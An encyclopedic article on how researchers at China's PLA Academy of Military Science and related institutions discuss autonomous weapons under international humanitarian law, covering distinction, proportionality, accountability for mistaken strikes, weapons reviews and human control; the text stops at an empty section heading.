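# Chinese military scholarship on autonomous weapons and the law of war: the PLA Academy of Military Science

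## The Academy, the law and the published record

The Academy of Military Science (AMS) is the main research institution of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Its researchers work on strategy, doctrine and technology, and a few have written on the law of war or on military uses of artificial intelligence. Autonomous weapon systems involve both subjects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined them in *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), a paper for UN talks, as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. This definition includes some weapons already in service. Lawyers and diplomats have argued for more than a decade over whether such weapons can comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, and over who is responsible when one causes unlawful harm. They also disagree about how much control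 people must keep. China states its official position on these questions at the UN. Its military researchers' views are harder to establish, because the PLA publishes selectively and few AMS texts are easy to obtain.

### The Academy and its lawyers

AMS dates from 1958 and reports directly to the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party commands the PLA. Joel Wuthnow, who studies the PLA at the US National Defense University, writes in China Brief's *China’s “New” Academy of Military Science* that the Commission sets the Academy research tasks and the Academy sends back reports. AMS also drafts China's defence white papers and publishes the journal *China Military Science*. Wuthnow considers the Academy's fundamental purpose to be writing internal guidelines on how Chinese forces fight, which Western militaries call doctrine. An AMS researcher therefore works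 fairly close to the people who decide, but an article by that researcher doesn't necessarily state policy.

Legal research at the Academy goes back at least to late 1986, when it set up a team to study China's defence legislation for the year 2000. *我国军事法学研究的现状和问题*, Zhang Jiantian's 1989 survey of Chinese military law research, records the team's creation. Military law was barely a discipline in China at the time. Zhang counted more than forty articles on it in 1987 and judged most of the early work shallow and scattered, though improving fast.

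The AMS unit that matters most today is the 军事法制研究院, which Wuthnow translates as the Military Legal Systems Institute and mentions only in a footnote. It was one of six research institutes from the PLA's former general departments that the Academy absorbed in 2017, as part of Xi Jinping's military reforms. Most of the six worked on technical subjects such as medicine, chemical defence and engineering. The legal institute's size, leadership and status since the merger are unclear from open sources. Roughly eighteen months after the merger, Wuthnow also reported that AMS scholars still worked largely within their own communities and that there were few examples of cooperation between institutes. An AMS engineer who writes about law may therefore not have consulted an AMS lawyer.

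The Academy has had some standing in the field abroad. In November 2011 it organised a conference in Beijing on IHL and peace operations with the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War. About 90 participants from 23 countries attended, according to the International Society (2018). Lieutenant General Liu Jixian, then both a vice-president of the Academy and chairman of China's Military Law Society, gave the keynote speech on how the PLA applies IHL.

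### The rules a weapon has to meet

The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that IHL prohibits some weapons in all circumstances and restricts how armed forces may use every other weapon. An autonomous weapon might be so uncontrollable that no use of it is lawful, or it might be lawful in open sea but unlawful in a town.

Distinction, one of three duties that govern attacks, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. The ICRC's study of customary law, in the chapter *区分平民与战斗员*, treats the rule on civilians and combatants as binding in both international and civil wars. It traces the idea from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 to Articles 48, 51(2) and 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which no state made a reservation.

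Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for "excessive", so a commander has to weigh two unlike things using the information available at the time. This is why lawyers often doubt that software could do it.

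Precautions are practical steps: verifying the target, choosing means and methods that reduce civilian harm, giving warnings where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody is watching. The ICRC asks in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a short set of questions and answers, whether such a system could cancel an attack that threatened disproportionate effects on civilians.

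How strictly to read these duties is disputed. Critics of autonomous weapons say the machines violate the principle of distinction because they cannot reliably tell legitimate targets from protected people. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that the critics misunderstand the principle, define autonomous weapons too broadly and overlook how militaries are developing and deploying them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) set out to identify what type and degree of human–machine interaction the law requires.

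Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty binds China, which has been a party to the Protocol since 1983. But each state chooses its own review procedure and need not publish the results, so outsiders have little way to tell how China conducts such reviews. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, found no known Chinese parallel to Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's public rules on autonomy in weapons.

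### The talks in Geneva

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the UN's term, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its full title, as given by Ulgen in *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". States add protocols to it on particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal expert meetings on LAWS began in 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017 and works by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text. The members have never agreed on a definition of LAWS, and China's 2022 working paper, which would ban only systems it labels "unacceptable", is one of several competing proposals. The Lieber Institute's *Weapons Law* noted that the group had completed its second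 session of 2025 with the treaty's Seventh Review Conference approaching. Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua University in Beijing that a major global convention on AI in warfare remained unlikely in the short term, according to Yang in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*.

### What AMS researchers have published

Two AMS authors with legal training have written about IHL for readers abroad. One is Senior Colonel He Xiaodong, a military lawyer and associate fellow of the Academy with a law degree from Bristol. His article in the ICRC's journal, *The Chinese humanitarian heritage and the dissemination of and education in international humanitarian law* (2001), begins with Confucius and Mencius and moves on to Mao's rules of discipline for the Red Army, which forbade soldiers to take even a needle from the masses or to maltreat captives.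 It then turns to modern law. China ratified the four Geneva Conventions in 1956 and both Additional Protocols in 1983, and its 1997 Criminal Law punishes soldiers who harm civilians or maltreat prisoners in wartime. Much of the article reads as official self-presentation, such as the claim that Chinese troops in the Korean War strictly observed humanitarian principles. The legal part is more useful because it shows an AMS lawyer treating the treaties as binding on the PLA and as enforced by holding individual soldiers criminally liable.

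Lieutenant Colonel Wang Wenjuan wrote the other text, ISDP's *The PLA and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a 28-page paper from a visiting fellowship at the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Sweden. According to her ISDP profile page, *Wang Wenjuan*, she had specialised in military law and the law of armed conflict and worked in the Academy's Department of Armed Forces Building Studies. Wang credits the PLA with remarkable results in spreading knowledge of IHL, but says that PLA regulations need to include more of its provisions and that practical training needs strengthening. Her mild criticism contrasts with the government's account. Gou Haibo, a foreign ministry official, told a conference reported by the ICRC that China had already integrated IHL into its military doctrines and disciplinary norms.

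Neither text is about autonomous weapons, and they are the only readily accessible works on IHL by AMS lawyers. Others may well exist in *China Military Science*, in the armed forces' newspaper *PLA Daily* or in Chinese law journals, and the Military Legal Systems Institute may do work that it never releases. Kania observes that Chinese military authors write of "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons", so a search for the last term alone would miss much of the relevant writing.

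Technologists wrote the AMS text closest to the subject. In 2019, Cai and colleagues listed the technical, ethical and strategic problems of military AI, including who is accountable when a weapon destroys civilian targets by mistake. Metcalf, a University of Virginia scholar, identifies Cai and colleagues as the Academy's specialists in AI and "intelligentized" systems, the PLA's word for AI-enabled ones, in a review of Chinese writings titled *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (2022).

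Current and former Academy staff have also commented on military AI at conferences and to the press, though neither of the two remarks described here contains a legal argument. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general, directed the Academy's centre on defence relations with the United States. The South China Morning Post reported that Yao told the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, that AI might reduce human casualties in combat but was also making conflict more likely. Yao is a strategist and was talking about stability between states. In September 2025 China Daily quoted You Guangrong, an AMS research fellow, calling for global collaboration in governing AI and warning that unmanned and AI-powered equipment blurs the line between military and non-military uses.

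AMS is also less prominent in the wider Chinese literature than its rank would suggest. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, searched a Chinese journal database for articles from 2020 to 2022, found 130 relevant to military AI, and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles to it. The National University of Defense Technology was the most common author affiliation, appearing 14 times. AMS was not among the seven most common, each of which appeared at least four times. The search keywords concerned weapons, deterrence and strategic stability, so the count is weak evidence about legal writing, but it suggests that most of what foreigners read as "PLA thinking" on AI comes from outside AMS.

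### Institutions often mistaken for AMS

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's science and engineering university. It is easily confused with AMS because NUDT staff also write on law and ethics, and because Yang Xuejun, the general who took over AMS in 2017, had been NUDT's president.

The National Defense University (NDU) trains officers and has issued its own version of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a title better known from the AMS editions, so citations need to specify the institution. NDU also appears to house much of the PLA's teaching of military law. China's report to the United Nations on the Additional Protocols lists the PLA's Xi'an Political Institute under seminars and training courses. An ICRC conference report names a senior colonel on the military law faculty at the Xi'an Political Academy, evidently the same school. A more recent ICRC biographical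 note, *Dan Xie*, places a Political Academy in Xi'an within NDU.

The most likely mistake is to attribute a civilian university's work to the PLA or AMS. China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing founded a military law institute inside its law school in 2003. CUPL's *The Institute for Military Law Studies* (2019) describes a staff of five who teach subjects including the law of armed conflict and publish an annual journal. Two of its professors, Qiang Li and Dan Xie, wrote *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law*, subtitled "A Chinese perspective", for the ICRC's blog in 2019. Both have military ties. Xie was a senior colonel and judge in the PLA's highest court before joining CUPL in 2012, and ICRC's *Qiang Li* lists Li as a member of a PLA Air Force expert board on "lawfare", the use of law as an instrument of conflict. The article is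 still the work of two university professors, and it would be wrong to cite it as the view of the PLA, let alone of AMS.

### Reading between the lines

Even a text from the right institution needs careful reading. Metcalf found no publicly available PLA policy on the ethics of military AI, and suggests this is because the PLA treats its specific plans for new technology as state secrets and because recommending policy is the Party's prerogative. A researcher who worries about accountability for LAWS will therefore avoid saying that the PLA should worry about it, and will instead summarise Western scholars who share the concern. On this account, an author's choice of foreign material may hint at the author's own views. Metcalf's best example is a PLA-funded study of the ethics of LAWS, published in 2021 by Zhang and Yang at NUDT, which cites no Chinese publications.

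*自主武器如何变革未来战争* (2019), by Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, follows the same pattern. Zhu directed an institute of national security and military strategy at NUDT, and Long was a master's student there. Their article discusses autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the ethics of killing by machine entirely through a review of a book by the American analyst Paul Scharre. They describe Scharre's central question, whether to hand life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines, and add that his standpoint has limitations but the book is a useful reference. A reader trained by Metcalf will see two PLA researchers putting the question to a Chinese audience at no risk to themselves, while other readers will see only a book review. The abstract fits both readings, and I expect the same of many such texts.

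A Chinese author's summary of foreign views can be mistaken for the author's own, and Bresnick's study contains a possible example. One Chinese article warned that cyberattacks could set off or escalate wars, and Bresnick counted this among the Chinese experts' concerns. A reviewer then pointed out that Chinese defence analysts rarely discuss escalation from cyberattack to physical conflict, and that the author might have been relaying a view more common in American writing. Bresnick kept the example and put the objection in a note. Metcalf's method has no obvious way to settle such a case, because a summary reads the same whether its author agrees with the view or is only reporting it.

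Not all PLA authors write indirectly. According to Metcalf, Cai and colleagues listed problems directly instead of presenting them through a foreign book, but held back from making a recommendation. Metcalf's point about withheld recommendations fits the AMS evidence better than the point about foreign scholars.

Bresnick does not claim that the authors in the sample have any influence within the PLA, and notes that even those with PLA posts may not know of its latest work or may lack permission to discuss it. Self-censorship can shape what they write, and state censorship can remove whole publications. When a PLA researcher summarizes a foreign worry, that is decent evidence that the researcher thought Chinese readers should know about it and that an editor was willing to print it. Attributing the worry to the Academy or the Central Military Commission requires further evidence, which the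 open record seldom supplies.

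## Whether autonomous weapons can obey the law, and who answers for violations

In 2019 Cai and three co-authors at AMS published a four-page article on the risks of military AI in a Chinese journal of operations research and systems engineering. Metcalf finds five ethical concerns in it. One, which Metcalf translates as "military law deficiencies", is how to determine accountability when an intelligent weapon destroys a civilian target by mistake. The authors also ask how to set rules for unmanned vehicles once an algorithm has the power to choose. They warn that commercial AI products could leak data on PLA personnel and show an enemy where the force is weak. They also fear one-sided wars of machines against people, and a superintelligence that improves itself and comes to control or even enslave humanity.

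Metcalf gives the legal concern one line and reports no answer to it. Cai and colleagues have a mistake in mind, so nobody in their case meant to kill civilians, and criminal law handles such cases badly. They see the shortcoming in the law, not the weapon. "Military law" might mean IHL, China's own military statutes or both. The four are AI specialists and seem to be raising a problem for lawyers to solve. No readily accessible text by an AMS lawyer addresses it.

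One other AMS author, Wang Yonghua, approaches the subject from the engineering side. Wang, who works in the Academy's Operational Theories and Regulations Department, argues that humanoid robots suit complex tasks because they resemble people in shape and structure, according to Defense One (2025). In a November commentary that Baptista described for Reuters in September 2026, Wang also wrote that humanoids still have unsolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence. A robot that misreads what is in front of it can't reliably spare civilians, but Wang doesn't make that connection in either report. The explicit claims about compliance come from other Chinese authors, most of them writing in military newspapers.

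### Telling civilians from fighters

Those claims are fairly recent. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, saw relatively little discussion within the PLA of legal or ethical limits on military AI, and wrote that the PLA had often treated international law as "legal warfare" rather than as a constraint on itself. By 2020 there was enough material to survey. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, read 52 articles that Chinese official media had published since October 2017. Three quarters came from outlets affiliated with the PLA. Eleven of the 52 raised ethical issues, including accountability, indiscriminate killing and numbness towards killing.

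Some of these writers say outright that autonomous systems cannot tell civilians from military personnel. A 2020 article in *PLA Daily*, which Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite, gives technical reasons for doubt. Deep-learning systems are hard to interpret and easy to attack, they make errors in recognising voices and images, and they may not recognise disguised targets. That last weakness could harm civilians indirectly, because an enemy who hides rocket launchers in delivery trucks gives the weapon's owners a reason to retrain it to suspect delivery trucks.

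Another article in the newspaper that year, PLA Daily (2020), gives more reasons why such errors would be hard to prevent. Armies routinely break into and sabotage each other's systems, and algorithms built on big data remain vulnerable to poisoned data. AI systems on the same battlefield can also conflict with each other, making accidents more likely. The article nevertheless predicts that states will field AI before it is robust or predictable, because no great power will risk falling behind. It calls this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off.

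Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2020, so these articles are better evidence of their authors' concerns than of what machines can do today. Defense One reports that researchers at NUDT recommend humanoid robots because fighting increasingly takes place in towns, industrial zones and farms, which are built for people. Civilians live and work in all three, so humanoid robots would face a harder form of the same difficulty.

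In August 2025 researchers at NUDT's test centre in Xi'an published a model of an urban assault in which six combat robots and accompanying troops clear an occupied building room by room. They projected that the equipment could be available within five to ten years. According to Baptista, the researchers did not specify the robots' weapons or rules of engagement, or explain how the robots would handle civilians. A robot in that building would also have to recognise a fighter who is wounded or surrendering, since IHL protects both. The ICRC has cautioned that signs of surrender may depend on context, conduct and intent. Baptista found no evidence that China has deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit.

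In July 2025, Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang warned in *PLA Daily* that humanoid robots might kill indiscriminately or by accident if armies used them routinely and in large numbers, and that "legal charges and moral condemnation" would be bound to follow. They urged ethical and legal research to avoid "moral pitfalls". Dang reports in *China’s military mouthpiece warns of ‘moral pitfalls’ of humanoid fighters* that they also said the robots clearly violate the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. But any effective weapon would fail that test, and IHL permits attacks on combatants, so Asimov's law is no guide to whether a humanoid could fight lawfully.

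The newspaper did not give the three authors' affiliations. The Yuan Yi among them may be the same person who also wrote in *PLA Daily* in October 2019, calling for international rules and proposing that a major power be the first to commit to not developing highly automated weapons or using them offensively. Pollpeter and Kerrigan summarise that earlier article but name no institution either. The three authors' article is commentary in the armed forces' newspaper, and citing it as AMS research would be a guess until someone establishes where they work.

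### Weighing harm and calling off an attack

Chinese military writers offer less on proportionality. Those surveyed by Pollpeter and Kerrigan stress that autonomous systems feel no compassion, regret or guilt, and so might cause unnecessary suffering or treat civilians, prisoners and the wounded inhumanely. This is a weak legal argument, because IHL requires a defensible judgment about expected harm and military advantage, which a person can make without pity. Human soldiers also break the same rules out of fear or revenge.

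Qiang Li and Dan Xie, the two professors at China University of Political Science and Law, make a better argument in their 2019 article for the ICRC's blog. They write that a machine can hardly identify a person's willingness to fight or understand the historical, cultural or religious value of an object, so they don't expect it to respect military necessity and proportionality. If the software can't distinguish a shrine from a storehouse, for example, it will misjudge the harm of destroying the shrine. Li and Xie conclude that highly lethal AI weapons must be totally prohibited, but concede that their argument may not persuade because it is essentially ethical.

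They were right to concede it. A commander could do the weighing before launch, for a known area and a short period, and leave the machine only to find targets within those limits. The weapon would then not have to make judgments about shrines. This works only while the commander's information remains accurate, which might be hours on an empty stretch of sea but less than a minute on a village street.

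The duty to take precautions still applies when the information behind an attack becomes outdated, and Yuan, Ma and Yue apparently recognised this. According to Red Hot Cyber's *China calls for ethical and legal review of military humanoid robots* (2025), which summarises a newspaper's report of their article, robots must be able to limit their use of force, stop an attack when necessary and avoid indiscriminate damage. These requirements correspond loosely to IHL's duties, although limiting force is not quite the same as judging whether expected civilian harm would be excessive.

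Stopping is technically demanding because the reason to stop is often something nobody foresaw. One weakness of AI listed in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey is that it can master a game such as Go but solves problems only within a specific range and copes badly with new situations. The Chinese authors were thinking of new enemy weapons and tactics, but the limitation applies equally when a targeted truck pulls over and lets out schoolchildren.

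Human approval beforehand would not necessarily help. Baptista mentions a *PLA Daily* article of July 2025, possibly a different one from Yuan, Ma and Yue's, that discussed authorising robots to fire on a living target after a person had verified it. Verification establishes who the target is at that moment, so if the robot fires two minutes later, someone or something still has to notice if the target has dropped his rifle in the meantime.

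### Who answers for a mistaken strike

Suppose an armed drone patrolling a road behind enemy lines mistakes a family's van for a military supply vehicle and fires without human approval. Cai and colleagues worried about this kind of mistake. An article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes a similar case involving a civilian convoy and raises the question of whether the developer, the operator, the commander or no one is responsible.

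Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu wrote in *PLA Daily* in April 2020 that a design flaw, a program defect or an operating error can make a smart weapon "short-circuit", and that designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors must then share the responsibility. They thought this made assigning responsibility after a war much harder, and they called the diffusion of responsibility an ethical dilemma. Metcalf, who translates the passage, gives no institution for either author.

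Li and Xie argue that people remain responsible for violations involving AI weapons. The weapons are not combatants and cannot bear legal responsibility, and nobody may escape blame by citing a machine's "error". Responsibility falls first on the end users, a view that Li and Xie attribute to "many Chinese researchers" without naming any. If a weapon acts with full autonomy and without human control, those who decided to use it, normally senior commanders and civilian officials, bear individual criminal responsibility for serious violations, and their state is also responsible.

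The drone operator's fault depends largely on what the job involved. An operator who watched live video, had time to abort and wasn't paying attention is at fault in the ordinary sense. If the operator only launched the drone on orders and had no video, holding the end user responsible first means starting with the person who knew least. Li and Xie derive this priority from Article 35(1) of Additional Protocol I, which says that the right of the parties to a conflict to choose methods of warfare "is not unlimited". That sentence restricts the warring parties and doesn't rank the people who work for them. Article 57, which Li and Xie cite only for precautions, would have been a better choice because it places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

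Article 57 and their rule for fully autonomous weapons both hold the commander responsible, but that doesn't necessarily make the commander guilty of a crime. Under the Protocol, an attack on civilians is a grave breach, which states must prosecute, only if the attacker acted wilfully. Lawyers usually take "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary carelessness. A commander who had read that the software mistakes vans for supply trucks at dusk, and sent the drone out at dusk anyway, might well be reckless. One who had good test results and reports of an empty road probably committed no crime, even though the family was killed.

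The Chinese authors disagree most sharply about the programmer's responsibility. In a 2018 article that Pollpeter and Kerrigan summarise, Chen Cong bases liability on the human role. Where AI only supplies data and predictions, commanders are responsible for the results. Where people decide together with a machine, they answer for human error. But where a system must act too fast for people to take part in the decision, as in air defence, its developer is liable. The drone in the example also decided alone. If speed was the reason, investigators would turn to the company that built it under Chen Cong's rule, but to the commander under Li and Xie's.

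Chen Cong's rule makes some sense, since the developer can correct the software and the commander can't read it. But it would encourage the use of more autonomous weapons, because their commanders would have less to fear, even though they still chose where and when to use them. Li and Xie's rule creates the opposite incentive. They don't excuse programmers, who share the duty to take feasible precautions, but they mainly propose that states agree on a new convention setting design standards. States would also be responsible for how their highly autonomous weapons are designed and programmed, and would have to give the programmers legal advisers.

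On paper, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible. The Protocol makes a warring party responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation if the case demands it, so no one has to find a guilty individual first. Wu and Qiao's list, as Metcalf translates it, names five kinds of people but not the state. If the state were added, it would owe the family compensation even when fault is divided among too many people to punish any of them. Adding it would still not put anyone on trial, a shortfall that Zhang and Yang at NUDT, among others, call a responsibility gap.

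Wu and Qiao therefore disagree with Li and Xie less than they seem to. Wu and Qiao describe how the causes of an accident are spread across many people, which is true of the van. A court needs a rule for which of those people to examine first, and Li and Xie supply one. The court would still lack proof of what the commander knew about the weapon.

### What a weapons review could settle beforehand

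An Article 36 review, the legal check that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, could supply some of that proof. Li and Xie set out four questions for the review: whether a specific treaty bans the weapon; whether it would cause superfluous injury, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment; whether it is likely to have the effects of an indiscriminate attack; and whether it accords with the Martens Clause. That clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" when no treaty rule applies.

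For the drone, the question about indiscriminate effects matters most. Reviewers could demand tests on the kinds of vehicle that civilians drive in the region, in bad light and with an opponent trying to fool the sensors. They could then approve the drone for use at sea and forbid it on roads with civilian traffic. A commander who ignored the restriction could hardly plead ignorance. Li and Xie also write that wrongful targeting by an AI weapon "is not a problem of the weapon itself". This is hard to reconcile with the question about indiscriminate effects, because the weapon is sometimes the problem and a review is meant to discover that before anyone uses it.

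A review of an autonomous weapon can't weigh the harm of a particular attack in advance, and its findings may no longer hold if the software keeps learning or is updated. In an article on such reviews, the Taiwanese military judge Liao Guiying (2022) identifies three obstacles: a lack of effective review and testing standards, doubts about whether the weapons can comply with IHL, and the way autonomy blurs the causal link to a responsible person. Liao proposes borrowing the American two-stage review, having lawyers and engineers work together during development, and basing responsibility on the military chain of command. The article comes from Taiwan's armed forces and doesn't cover PLA practice, but it shows how specific a military lawyer writing in Chinese can be in public.

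Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026) that China does not publish detailed Article 36 weapons-review procedures "comparable to those of ...". Article 70 of China's National Defense Law affirms the duty to observe treaties, and PLA standards and directives refer to IHL principles. Outsiders cannot see whether or how China applies these general commitments when it develops a weapon.

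Mako also argues that China subordinates legal safeguards to speed, but his evidence is mostly an absence of documents. For instance, public material on Chinese export drones gives little sign that designers built in abort functions or automated target discrimination from the start. The PLA treats its plans for new technology as state secrets, so this absence is weak evidence of what engineers and lawyers do in private. Mako's narrower finding, that no detailed procedure is public, is much firmer. He also concedes that Western systems "are not uniformly transparent or compliant either", though he considers their reviews more institutionalised and more open to outside scrutiny.

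The missing information matters in practice. In March 2026 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group demonstrated a swarm in which one operator directed up to 96 drones. The company said the swarm's algorithms could distinguish between targets autonomously. A reviewer would want to know how often those algorithms mistake a van for a supply truck, and what the operator is told about such errors. In 2019 Li and Xie called for national transparency mechanisms and wanted the states most advanced in AI to set an example.

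## Human control in Chinese military writing

People can control an attack at several points. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) divides a precision strike into four steps (finding and identifying the target, tracking it, firing, and assessing the result), with command and control throughout. Before the first step, a commander sets the kinds of target, the area and the duration. During identification, someone can check whether a suspected supply truck really is one. While the weapon tracks the truck, someone can notice children climbing into the back. At the moment of firing, a person can approve or forbid the shot, and afterwards decide whether to fire again.

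A weapon with a human in the loop fires only if the operator approves, so it doesn't fire if the operator looks away or the radio link fails. With a human on the loop, it fires unless the operator stops it, so the same lapse allows the shot. A human out of the loop can't intervene. These labels usually describe the moment of firing, and software may handle the earlier steps even when a person can approve or stop the shot. The PLA Daily contributor expects algorithms to recognise people by biometric features and predict their movements, and wants commanders to combine the results with their own experience. But an officer with ten seconds and no other information will mostly be approving the algorithm's results.

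### What AMS authors have written about control

No readily accessible AMS text sets out how much control people should keep over a weapon. Cai and colleagues come closest when they ask about rules for unmanned vehicles whose algorithms have the power to choose. Metcalf thinks all five of their ethical concerns imply that intelligent systems might act independently or in ways nobody anticipated, but this fits their fear of a superintelligence better than their fear of leaked personnel data. Cai and colleagues regard loss of control as a danger, but Metcalf's account of their article doesn't show whether they would want an operator to approve every shot.

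Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey of 52 articles gives some indirect evidence of the Academy's views. AMS authors wrote more than a quarter of the articles, a much larger share than in Bresnick's sample of journal articles. Most writers in the survey want people to stay in command, though with limited control at the tactical level. A minority expects machines to replace people entirely. This is only a hint of the Academy's views, because the majority view in the whole sample may not be the majority view among its AMS authors.

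The Academy's journal, *China Military Science*, has also published on the subject. In August 2026 the Ukrainian news site InternetUA described an article there by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wants algorithms to draw up optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. In a second article in the journal, scholars from that university and NUDT proposed that people and machines make decisions together. Neither article presents the view of an AMS author.

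Other PLA writers say much more about human control, and they face three pressures that are easy to confuse. The law requires that a person be accountable for an attack. The Party wants absolute control over the armed forces. The speed of combat makes it risky to wait for anyone's approval.

### A person who can answer for the attack

Human control makes it fair to hold a commander responsible because it gives him knowledge and the chance to act. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that a writer in PLA Daily argued on New Year's Eve 2024 that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", partly to ensure accountability. But The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that the same writer preferred a model in which humans plan and AI executes. If execution includes firing, humans would control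 the start of the attack but perhaps nothing after it.

PLA Daily often publishes assurances of human control over AI. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles that explicitly give a human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share rose only from just under 5 per cent to about 6. Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, finds that the usual justification is professional, namely that only a commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Because Lim matched phrases such as "human-in-the-loop", the count could include articles that treat human-in-the-loop control as a passing stage.

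The newspaper has also printed the opposite view. In March 2021 it ran a column by two writers, Liang and Hong, on whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in future wars. Liang argued that they would, because people have always tried to improve their military capabilities and intelligent weapons are the next step. Liang predicted that unmanned systems would eventually carry out nearly all combat operations and that very few people would die. Deaths would be that low only if both sides had these systems and fought somewhere without civilians.

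Hong replied that people design the systems, start the wars and command the operations, so combat without people on the battlefield still needs people in control. Hong then turned to ethics and the law of war. American drones had killed many civilians in Southwest Asia, and Hong blamed remote fighting for making it easier to decide to go to war and for weakening moral restraint on the battlefield. Hong's remedy was for humans to keep the "right to fire". This rule would be useful because it would stop a machine from choosing to kill by itself, but American crews already had that right when they fired on those civilians, and the rule would leave crews as far from their targets as before.

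Metcalf translates the exchange without giving either writer's institution. Because the two published opinions are nearly opposite, Metcalf infers that the PLA is undecided. The column ended by asking readers to work on the open questions.

Zhang and Yang at NUDT tie human control more closely to IHL. They describe three dilemmas of LAWS. The first, "algorithmic differentiation", is that software takes on the duty of distinction. The second, weighing military need against collateral damage, corresponds to proportionality. The third is the responsibility gap, which they attribute to removing people from lethal decisions. They conclude that the best weapon system for now combines humans and machines, because it keeps the safety and stability of human judgment and the advantages of automation.

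Metcalf calls Zhang and Yang's formula, a combination of humans and machines, "meaningful human control". The label is generous, because the formula could describe an operator who studies each target for five minutes or one who glances at a screen of moving dots. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) find "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of the subject, and the formula is broad enough to include most of them.

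### An army that obeys the Party

Metcalf considers the Party's command of the PLA the main difficulty with autonomous weapons, because the Party wants their capabilities but also demands absolute control of the force that would use them. Metcalf describes PLA ethics training as teaching that right conduct follows from the Party's guidance. By that reasoning, a weapon that acts on its own would be an ethical problem even if it harmed no one.

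Metcalf adds that anyone who operates LAWS must at some point give up control to the AI, and that current PLA doctrine does not accept this. He cites no regulation for the claim. A gunner also gives up control of a shell once it leaves the barrel, so the objection must be to letting the AI choose the target.

The texts contain less evidence of the political motive than one would expect. Metcalf acknowledges that none of the PLA sources on AI ethics discusses the Party, and he suggests that its role goes without saying. Lim found that PLA Daily defends human command in operational language more than 20 times as often as in the language of Party control. He warns against reading too much into the ratio, since professional responsibility and Party control aren't separate in the Chinese military, and an argument about commanders can serve a political purpose.

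Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, reach a conclusion closer to Metcalf's. They set out to map China's domestic debate systematically, using official, military and academic sources, and identify three principles in it: ethics depends on each state's sovereignty and is not universal; human control is paramount, and the Party leads it; and ambiguity is deliberate, because it lets China cooperate abroad while protecting its national security. Their finding and Lim's can both be right, because Lim counted words in one newspaper, while they interpreted a wider range of texts. They also stress that Chinese authors debate the ethics of military AI instead of rejecting it.

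Chinese military writers' principles matter for international humanitarian law (IHL) because its treaties set the same duties for every party. If human control chiefly means control by the Party, an outsider can't assume that a Chinese author who endorses it is thinking of protecting civilians. The deliberate ambiguity makes the author's intent even harder to determine.

The Party's interest does not always favour commanders, either. Xi Jinping has purged so many generals that by August 2026 only he and one other member remained on the seven-seat Central Military Commission. Lim discusses an argument by Bresnick and two colleagues that leaders who distrust their officers may turn to AI decision aids to compensate. That idea has almost no support in PLA Daily, and CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) mentions an article according to which Xi himself regards humans, not machines,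 as the decisive factor. Still, InternetUA reports that in July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI. The argument Lim discusses is about decision aids, not weapons, but a leader who distrusts his officers might well prefer a weapon programmed by headquarters to one that leaves an officer a choice, and Party-led human control could then mean control by a few people far from the target.

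### Too little time to approve each shot

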